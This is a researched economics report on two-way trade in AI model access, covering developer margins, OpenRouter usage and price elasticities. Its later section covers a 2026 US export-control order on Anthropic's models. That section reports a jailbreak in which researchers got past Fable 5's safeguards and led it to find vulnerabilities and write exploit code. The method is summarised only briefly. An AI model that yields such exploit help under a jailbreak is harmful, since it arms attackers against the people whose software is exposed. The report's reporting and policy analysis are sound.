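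In Krugman's model, the price is βw/θ, so the cost of serving customers is a share θ of revenue and the gross margin is 1 − θ. MiniMax's latest margin would make θ about 0.82 and the elasticity of demand, σ, about 5.6. SemiAnalysis's figure for Anthropic would make θ 0.15 and σ about 1.2, so a 10% price rise would reduce the quantity Anthropic sells by only about 11%. The model assumes the same θ for the whole industry, so it cannot fit both companies' margins.

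Part of the difference in margins may come from accounting, but competition in quality would also produce a leader with a high margin and followers with low ones. Customers who need the best model have few alternatives, while those who choose MiniMax for its price can easily switch to another cheap model. Anthropic may also get more work out of each chip. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of inference computing rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million within a year.

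The accounts give only an approximate value for β, because gross margin reflects average cost, not marginal cost. Z.ai credited part of its improvement to spreading fixed costs over more tokens, so its average cost is probably higher than its marginal cost. MiniMax's margin fell from about 34% in the second half of 2025 (full-year figures minus first-half figures) to 17.9% in the following six months, even though revenue more than doubled, so scale alone evidently does not make serving customers cheap. MiniMax kept only 6 or 7 cents of each additional dollar of revenue after direct costs, possibly because its business was shifting from apps to API access.

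Developers' statements about falling costs also need care. Z.ai reported that its cost per token had dropped by 80% since the start of 2026 and that its average API price had risen by about 101%. In 2025, its cloud service had a margin of 18.9%, so tokens that sold for 100 yuan cost about 81 yuan to supply. If both changes applied to those tokens, they would now sell for 201 yuan and cost 16 yuan, a margin of about 92%, but the actual margin for the half-year was 24.6%. Most of the change may have come late in the half-year or after it, or the cost and price figures may describe different models.

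### Development costs and breaking even

Under Krugman's free-entry condition, gross profit just covers the fixed cost α. The closest item to α in the accounts is research and development spending. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026 and made a gross profit of $20.8 million. At its current margin, it would have needed about 14 times as much revenue to cover that spending. At an 85% margin, three times as much would have been enough. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development, about 8.5 times its gross profit.

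These companies are not at the break-even point in Krugman's model. Investors are paying for most of their development in the hope of later profits. In July 2026, Z.ai raised HK$31.4 billion (about 27 billion yuan) by selling new shares, enough to fund more than six years of research and development at its current rate of spending. Such funding lets developers enter the market and export long before sales cover their costs, so there may be more developers today than the market can support.

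Anthropic was much closer to breaking even in 2026 than OpenAI was in 2025. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic had its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. It then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Over the first nine months of the year, its operating loss was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, about 2.6 times its revenue.

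Foreign customers help to pay for development, as in Krugman's model. If a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from abroad and the inference margin was 85%, foreign sales brought in about $4.8 billion more than it cost to serve those customers.

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure per dollar of revenue fell by 73% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but this does not establish increasing returns. Revenue was nearly 15 times as high as a year earlier, while the spending was only four times as high. Increasing returns means a lower average cost at a given level of technology, and the technology changed during the year. SemiAnalysis's analysts pointed to new hardware, more efficient systems and better models. A better model can command a higher price, which raises revenue without lowering costs.

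A developer also has to keep paying for new models. About 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April, according to SemiAnalysis. The developer therefore has only a short time to recover each model's cost, even if nobody copies it. This makes an annual research budget a better guide to α than the cost of any single training run, although the budget includes experiments and work on future models that today's customers never use.

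The division between fixed and marginal costs also depends on how far ahead a company commits itself. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Once it has promised to pay for a data centre, that cost stays the same however many customers the chips serve. In the short run, the cost of one more answer on an idle chip is mostly electricity. Over a decade, more customers require more chips, so β has to include their cost.

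When capacity runs out, marginal cost can rise sharply. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, equal to about 29% of its revenue, on computing under short-term contracts. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, such computing costs significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Krugman's constant β leaves out such shortages, which also affect how much a developer loses by giving up a foreign customer. If its chips are idle, it loses nearly the whole payment, but if they are scarce, it can serve someone else or cancel its most expensive contracts.

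### From foreign revenue to exports

Foreign revenue in company accounts differs from exports because it includes sales by foreign subsidiaries, which the parent company's home country does not record as its exports.

Resale through cloud companies adds to the uncertainty. If a German firm buys access to Claude from Amazon, Anthropic could assign the revenue to Germany, where the user is, or to the United States, where its direct customer is. In the extreme case, Anthropic would count all partner sales as American. All of its foreign revenue would then come from the 53% of sales it makes directly, and about 63% of those direct sales would be foreign. If the partners' customers were just as international, Anthropic's true foreign share would also be about 63%, rather than a third.

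Resale also affects the size of the figures. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces gross, so it counts everything the customer pays. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100, whereas a developer that records sales net would report $80. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI treat some of these sales differently, so their totals are not directly comparable. For total American exports, the difference matters only if the cloud company that keeps the $20 is foreign. If it is American, the foreign customer's full $100 goes to the United States either way.

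Not all the revenue comes from access to frontier language models. In the first half of 2025, MiniMax earned 70% of its revenue from consumer products and other apps, including the video generator Hailuo AI and the chat app Talkie. API access and other business services grew from 30% of revenue in that period to 63% in the first half of 2026. If foreign customers bought the same mix as customers overall, those services made up about $45 million of MiniMax's $70.8 million in foreign sales. Anthropic earned most of its revenue from sources other than subscriptions, so the index above partly compares American model access with Chinese entertainment and video apps. As with Canadian vehicles and parts, a narrower definition of the industry could lower the index.

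Chinese developers' sales understate foreign use of their models, probably by more than Anthropic's sales do, because some of the Chinese models are free to download. Z.ai publishes model weights, and MiniMax released the weights of its H3 video model in 2026.

AI companies may also spend their export earnings on imported computing. MiniMax earned $70.8 million abroad in the first half of 2026, but at its average margin it kept about $12.6 million after the cost of serving those customers. If it rented the computers from foreign companies, most of the export earnings left China again. More stayed in China if it used data centres there, though some may have paid for imported chips. Z.ai reported using more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips for inference, which would keep more of its export earnings in China.

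Official statistics cannot fill these gaps because they have no separate line for AI models. MiniMax's foreign revenue in 2025 was equal to less than 0.2% of China's surplus in digital services, so even a doubling of those sales would not have noticeably changed the published total. A usable estimate would require each developer to report sales by the customer's country, separate model access from other products, and include resale through cloud companies.

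## Usage data and demand studies as evidence of variety

Krugman's mechanism requires customers to want different varieties of AI model, not just better or cheaper ones. Company accounts show what customers paid, but not which of these they wanted. Usage records show which models people choose, and demand studies estimate how people respond to prices and new releases.

### Use by the developer's country

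The most detailed public usage records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models through a single API. Customers can switch models by changing one line of text, and they pay the listed price plus a small fee. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, covers more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens. Their share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%.

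Chinese models have since overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. They handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies used there in July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Another estimate put the share at 63% in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading American laboratories had 23% of all OpenRouter traffic that month, although their total use was still growing.

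Anthropic accounted for about 12% of the tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). Its customers therefore paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else on the platform.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mostly app developers, disproportionately at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of the tokens. Large companies with negotiated contracts are largely absent, as are people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The platform is also small, handling just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry handled that many in a single quarter. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish research on their own users, but it does not cover rival models.

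More than half of OpenRouter's usage in 2025 came from outside the United States, and Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31% during the study. These figures rely on billing addresses, so a multinational that pays from one office counts as a customer in that office's country.

A rough calculation shows how much the pattern changed. It assumes that American customers use half of the tokens, that customers everywhere choose the same mix unless the data show otherwise, and that any use of a foreign model counts as trade. On the 2025 averages, out of every 100 tokens, Americans used 6.5 from Chinese open models and foreigners used 35 from American closed models, if we treat all closed models from outside China as American. The Grubel–Lloyd index for these two flows is 0.31. On the July 2026 shares, Americans used 30 tokens from Chinese models and foreigners used 11.5 from the leading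 American laboratories, which gives an index of 0.55. The United States went from net exporter to net importer in tokens, but it was probably still a net exporter in dollars, because Anthropic alone took half of the spending.

### Open weights and unrecorded trade

Much of this use would not appear in trade statistics, because companies other than the developer can host open weights. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies serving models through OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 about a year earlier, and 14 open models had at least ten hosts each. An American company that uses a Chinese model adds to recorded imports only if it pays a foreign host, such as the developer's own service.

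A majority of OpenRouter's tokens can bring Chinese developers only modest export earnings. The research firm Sacra estimated that OpenRouter's revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026 (Asplund, 2026, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*). If all of that came from its standard 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year. Half of that spending went to Anthropic, leaving at most about $1.3 billion for all other models, including every Chinese one, and the hosts kept part of it.

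OpenRouter's data do not cover open models that companies run on their own machines, a practice that Aubakirova and colleagues noted is most common with small models. Downloads give some idea of such use. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, citing Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts Chinese models at 17.1% of developers' downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models at 15.8%.

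Download counts measure use poorly, because one copy may serve millions of people while another sits unused. The developer's nationality also does not show where the model was downloaded. But each download from abroad makes another variety available in that country, and the developer receives no payment toward the model's fixed cost.

### Customers who use several models

In Krugman's 1980 model, everyone buys some of every variety. Many people do use more than one AI assistant. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82% of 170 active users reported using at least two, and 53% reported using three or more. Using several assistants does not establish that they wanted variety. Among the 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, so some may have been looking for a replacement.

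Demirer and colleagues had better data on companies, from Microsoft's Azure cloud service between July 2023 and June 2025. The share of companies using several models in a given month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. But most of those companies gave more than 90% of their usage to one model, which suggests they were mainly experimenting. A substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their work.

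The Azure data cannot show whether companies combine models from different countries, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on the service during most of that period. A company that used GPT on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would also look like a single-model customer in this data.

OpenRouter users also commonly try models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) followed new accounts at five frontier developers. Between 41% and 58% used the same developer again within twelve weeks, but only 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week.

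Some businesses now use software to send each query to the most suitable model, which is called routing. They do this to save money and improve security, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). A company that sends only its hard questions to an expensive model regularly uses several models, but it may choose them for quality and price rather than for variety.

If each customer has a single favourite, as in Lancaster's version of the theory, the relevant evidence is whether customers switch when a rival releases something new and whether different groups prefer different models.

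### Customers gained and lost after a release

In an early study of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) found that some new models mainly attracted new use, while others drew users away from existing models. Demirer and colleagues extended this work by comparing use in the 20 days before and after several releases.

After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. Claude 4 Sonnet later replaced much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's use in the same way. By contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 added to total use when they came out, without an obvious loss for other models. A free offer in a popular coding app helped Grok Code Fast 1, which came out in August 2025.

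In Krugman's model, a new variety takes the same proportion of sales from every existing one. The Claude releases did not fit this prediction, which suggests that customers regarded successive versions as close substitutes but saw other companies' models as different products. The evidence is limited because nobody randomly assigned access to the new models, so another event in the same weeks could have affected the results.

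Over a longer period, rivals matter much more. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026 and defines frontier versions as those in the top tenth by capability when they appeared. Among 28 such versions still on sale a year later, the median version's share of tokens fell by 91% between its fourth and fifty-second weeks. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took 14%, or about a third under a different assumption about how closely they compete.

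To calculate this, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the appeal of versions at least 26 weeks old stays constant. When they applied this assumption only to versions at least a year old, the rivals' part fell to 53%. A version can lose share without losing sales. The platform's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median version's revenue fell by only 8%. Most of the new spending went to newer models.

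The short case studies could easily miss this gradual loss. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version typically faced a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks, so the periods before and after any one release both included other releases. Brand loyalty may keep customers with a developer for a few weeks, but it does little to stop an old model from losing them over a year.

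### Responses to price

Several studies have used OpenRouter data to estimate how strongly customers respond to price, which gives a rough check on Krugman's σ, the elasticity of substitution. One is *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University. An elasticity of −0.7 means that use is about 0.7% lower when the price is 1% higher.

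| Study | What it compares | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Models at different prices, without adjusting for quality | −0.05 to −0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | −1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of similar models from one developer | −0.78 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model versions, adjusting for benchmark scores | About −0.7 |

Three of the four estimates are too small to be σ, which is always above 1 in Krugman's model. With a demand elasticity of −0.7, a developer that raised its price by 10% would lose about 6% of its sales, but its revenue would rise by 3%. Its costs would also fall, so it would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive to price.

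The most likely explanation is that the estimates are too close to zero. Developers rarely change the price of an existing model, so the studies mostly compare expensive models with cheap ones. If the expensive ones are better in ways that benchmarks don't measure, customers will appear less sensitive to price than they are. Zhang and colleagues looked for events that changed prices for reasons unrelated to quality but found none that solved this problem. Lisk's result also depends on a guess about the size of the whole market, and a different guess changes the elasticity from −0.78 to −1.10. Developers may also charge less than the most profitable price to attract customers.

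Demirer and colleagues avoided the quality problem by comparing companies that host the same model weights, so their estimate measures competition between hosts, not between varieties. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

Lisk's most useful result is that models compete more closely with others of the same kind (open or closed) than with models of the other kind. A 10% price increase for one group of models raised use of other models of the same kind by about 1.3% on average, and use of models of the other kind by less than 0.1%. Because most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and the leading American ones usually do not, this suggests that American and Chinese models were weak substitutes.

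Lisk's data end in February 2026, however, just before the large rise in Chinese models' share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an earlier study that also found a strong preference for closed models. Between May and September 2025, closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, although open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of their performance. Customers may have stayed because switching was difficult or expensive, then moved when the cheaper models became good enough. Since use of the American models continued to grow, some of the increase in Chinese models' share must have come from new work.

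### The unit-value test

Trade economists often use prices to distinguish horizontal two-way trade, in different varieties, from vertical two-way trade, in different qualities. They divide the value of a country's exports by the quantity to get a unit value, and do the same for its imports. If the export unit value is within 15% of the import unit value, they classify the trade as horizontal. Otherwise they classify it as vertical, because they assume that a higher price reflects higher quality.

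For AI models, the obvious unit is a million tokens. The table applies the test to the average prices customers paid in 2025, taken from Aubakirova and colleagues. Newer models have since appeared, but these prices are more informative than list prices because they reflect discounts for repeated text.

| Models compared | Price per million tokens | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 | $1.94 and $0.39 | 4.9 | Vertical |
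| Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 | $0.15 and $0.39 | 0.37 | Vertical |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.96 and $1.94 | 1.01 | Horizontal |

The comparison between Claude and DeepSeek suggests that the United States exports high-quality models and imports cheaper ones. But if Gemini 2.0 Flash, another popular American model, replaces Claude, the American model is the cheaper one. The test also misclassifies a difference in quality as one in variety when it compares the two Claude models, though that comparison doesn't involve trade between countries. Claude Sonnet 4 was an improved version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at nearly the same price.

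Price is an especially poor guide to quality when some weights are free to copy. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. The test would therefore classify trade between an open and a closed model as vertical even if the two were equally good. Development costs may also matter. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that American models cost 63 times as much to train as Chinese ones, mainly because of differences in design, not cheaper computing.

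Price per token also differs from price per task. Suppose a programming task takes 100,000 tokens with Claude Sonnet 4 and 300,000 with DeepSeek V3. At the prices above, an attempt costs 19 cents with Claude and 12 cents with DeepSeek, so Claude is 4.9 times as expensive per token but only 1.6 times as expensive per attempt. Now suppose that an employee spends a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, and that Claude succeeds 90% of the time and DeepSeek 60%. A finished task then costs $1.33 with Claude and $1.86 with DeepSeek, which makes Claude cheaper to use despite its higher price per token.

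Customers seem to take into account how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and the customer usually pays for those tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the same capability and price per token, a reasoning model had about a seventh of the share of other models. They attributed this to the extra tokens reasoning models need per task. A useful unit-value test would compare the cost of finished tasks, which trade statistics do not record.

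### Specialities and quality

If models specialise, different models should lead in different uses. Demirer and colleagues examined twelve kinds of use, from programming to translation, and no model led in all of them. Google's models led in just over half. Anthropic's led in programming until Grok Code Fast 1 overtook them. Models with similar benchmark scores often led in different uses.

Concentration shows the same pattern. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of squared percentage market shares, so it is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal firms. It was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation, but clearly lower for the platform as a whole. Each use had a few dominant developers, and they were not always the same ones. In a 2026 article also titled *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis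 again found large differences between models in both quality and variety.

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are both families of cheap, open Chinese models, but customers used them for different tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's use, whereas programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's. A ranking from worst to best would not explain this difference.

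Other differences between uses reflect quality. In late 2025, the models that customers chose for programming averaged 0.51 on the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used, compared with 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. Customers may agree on which model is best but not find it worth the price for simple work.

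Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly customers respond to quality. They combined many benchmarks into one measure of capability and found that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share by about fifteen. The effect ranged from less than twofold in trivia to about twentyfold in programming. Frontier versions lost half of their share of programming in nine weeks and half of their share of role-play in 29 weeks, while their share of translation did not fall.

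These estimates allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. The average capability of the models in use rose by about one standard deviation a year. If two developers charge the same price, one that is three months behind will sell about half as many tokens as the leader, and one that is a year behind will sell about a fifteenth as many. Some customers prefer the trailing developer's model even though it scores lower, as Krugman's theory requires, but quality matters a great deal.

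A follower can make up for lower quality by charging less. On the same estimates, a developer three months behind the leader would have to charge about 63% less to sell as many tokens, and one a year behind would have to charge about 98% less. The discounts needed are probably smaller in practice, because customers are probably more price-sensitive than estimated. Variety can therefore support two-way trade between countries whose best models are a few months apart. If the gap is much wider, the lagging country's exports will depend mainly on low prices and on uses where capability matters less.

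## US controls on model access and the order of June 2026

When a customer in Toronto pays to use a model in San Francisco, economists count the sale as an export, but American export-control law long did not. The law covered things a foreigner could obtain, such as chips, software and technical information, but not the use of a program that stayed on an American server. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models. The order lasted 18 days and was the first use of American export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

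### What American rules reach

The table shows how American rules treat the different ways of exporting AI.

| What foreigners obtain | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licence required for China and many other countries, including five added in November |
| Computing on such chips in foreign data centres | Licence required for the chips if the data centre supplies a lot of computing to Chinese and certain other companies |
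| Closed model weights | No dedicated control; the government never enforced a rule of January 2025 and has now removed it |
| Access to a hosted model | No general control; one order, in force from June 12 to June 30, 2026 |

The chip controls date from October 2022, and the government has tightened them since, with some reversals. Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them abroad. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

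Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million on BIS's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, whether in one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already supply this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

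The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the seller reports the sale. If ByteDance wanted to sell model access to Brazilians from a data centre in Brazil, it would need a licence for the American chips there. The licence covers the chips, not their use over the internet, so BIS did not have to decide whether remote use is itself an export.

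The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a control on the weights of certain advanced models and a worldwide licensing requirement for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

Hosted access had no such control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that cloud companies have relied on. In those opinions, BIS held that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access, but the bill had not become law when the Commerce Department issued its order.

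The government also promotes AI exports through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump set up by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can help with finance and diplomacy.

### Barriers between the United States and China

American developers had kept their models from Chinese customers before any export control required it. OpenAI began blocking API use from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve. The reports of distillation suggest that these bans do not fully block access. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, also mentions reports that China gained access to Mythos.

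China also requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it opens, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). More than 700 large models had registered by the end of 2025. An American developer would therefore need the Chinese government's approval, as well as a change in its own policy, to offer its chatbot to the Chinese public.

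American limits on Chinese models are narrower. Texas and New York, for example, barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. Private companies may generally use Chinese models, and use them heavily on OpenRouter.

These barriers make direct trade between the United States and China a poor test of Krugman's theory. Company policy and law should keep official American sales of model access to China close to zero, so a Grubel–Lloyd index near zero would not indicate a lack of demand for foreign varieties.

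### The order and the reasons for it

Anthropic had withheld its first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, from the public since April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could use the model to secure their systems. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that the programme grew from roughly 50 organisations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. The new partners included organisations in Britain, France, India and Japan. Anthropic was therefore already choosing which foreign organisations could use the most restricted American model.

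On June 9, Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying model, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 came with safeguards that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past the safeguards, a technique called a jailbreak. In response to these prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

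The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

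Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. A billing address may show that a customer is in Chicago, but not whether they are American. So the company shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available worldwide.

The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. It gave Anthropic no specific evidence. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, explained more of the government's case in public, in an account that Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration turned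 to export controls after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. Press reports also mentioned suspicions that Chinese labs were distilling the models.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It warned that holding every developer to the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases.

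To support its case, Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are correct, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did not deny them the capability that had prompted the order, since they could get it from Moonshot, a Chinese developer.

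However, these tests are Anthropic's own and concern only the technique that Amazon reported. A jailbreak that unlocked everything the underlying model could do would be far more serious, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The government's fear of what a hostile user might do with such a jailbreak was reasonable, but the available evidence does not show that anyone had found one.

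The order also fits poorly with other American policy. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who objected that the government favoured exporting advanced chips to China while barring Britons from the best American models. Some observers saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

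Two weeks later, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government therefore put pressure on OpenAI as well as Anthropic, although only Anthropic received a formal order.

### Whether using a model is an export

BIS used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a general rule would normally need. It had used such letters before to restrict chip sales to China. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as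 China and Russia.

Whether these powers cover a hosted model depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the model's weights the best fit, because they are the technology itself. But a customer who uses an API never receives the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

The government might instead treat certain answers as the export. Its regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use other controlled items. Code or instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. Help with a spreadsheet could not, so a ban on all foreign use would also require the argument that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers.

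The broadest reading is that access to the running model is itself a release of technology, whatever the customer asks. This reading conflicts with BIS's three advisory opinions. The House bill also counts against it, since Congress would not need to grant BIS a power it already had. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify which controlled items the models were necessary for. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner. The firm accepts that public information about the models' hacking ability gave BIS some factual basis for its concern.

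Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick similar questions in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the Department had skipped a consultation that the 2018 Act requires, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capabilities.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned. BIS's summary of its November rule does not mention hosted models, so the question of the government's authority remains unsettled. A developer that receives another such letter would probably comply first, as Anthropic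 did, because the penalties are severe and a lawsuit may take longer than the order lasts.

### How access returned

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again.

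The Department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the product is now slightly less useful to customers everywhere.

Lutnick attached conditions. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said the Department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with government testers, and set aside computing power for government research.

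Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order withdrew it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access.

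ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The formal order accounts for only 18 days of that delay. For the rest, export-control law allowed Anthropic to supply the model, but the company was coordinating with the government on which foreign partners to admit. ENISA had alternatives, as it had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

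### Rivals' announcements

Other developers quickly used the order in their marketing. On June 13, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights under a permissive licence and promised access without borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

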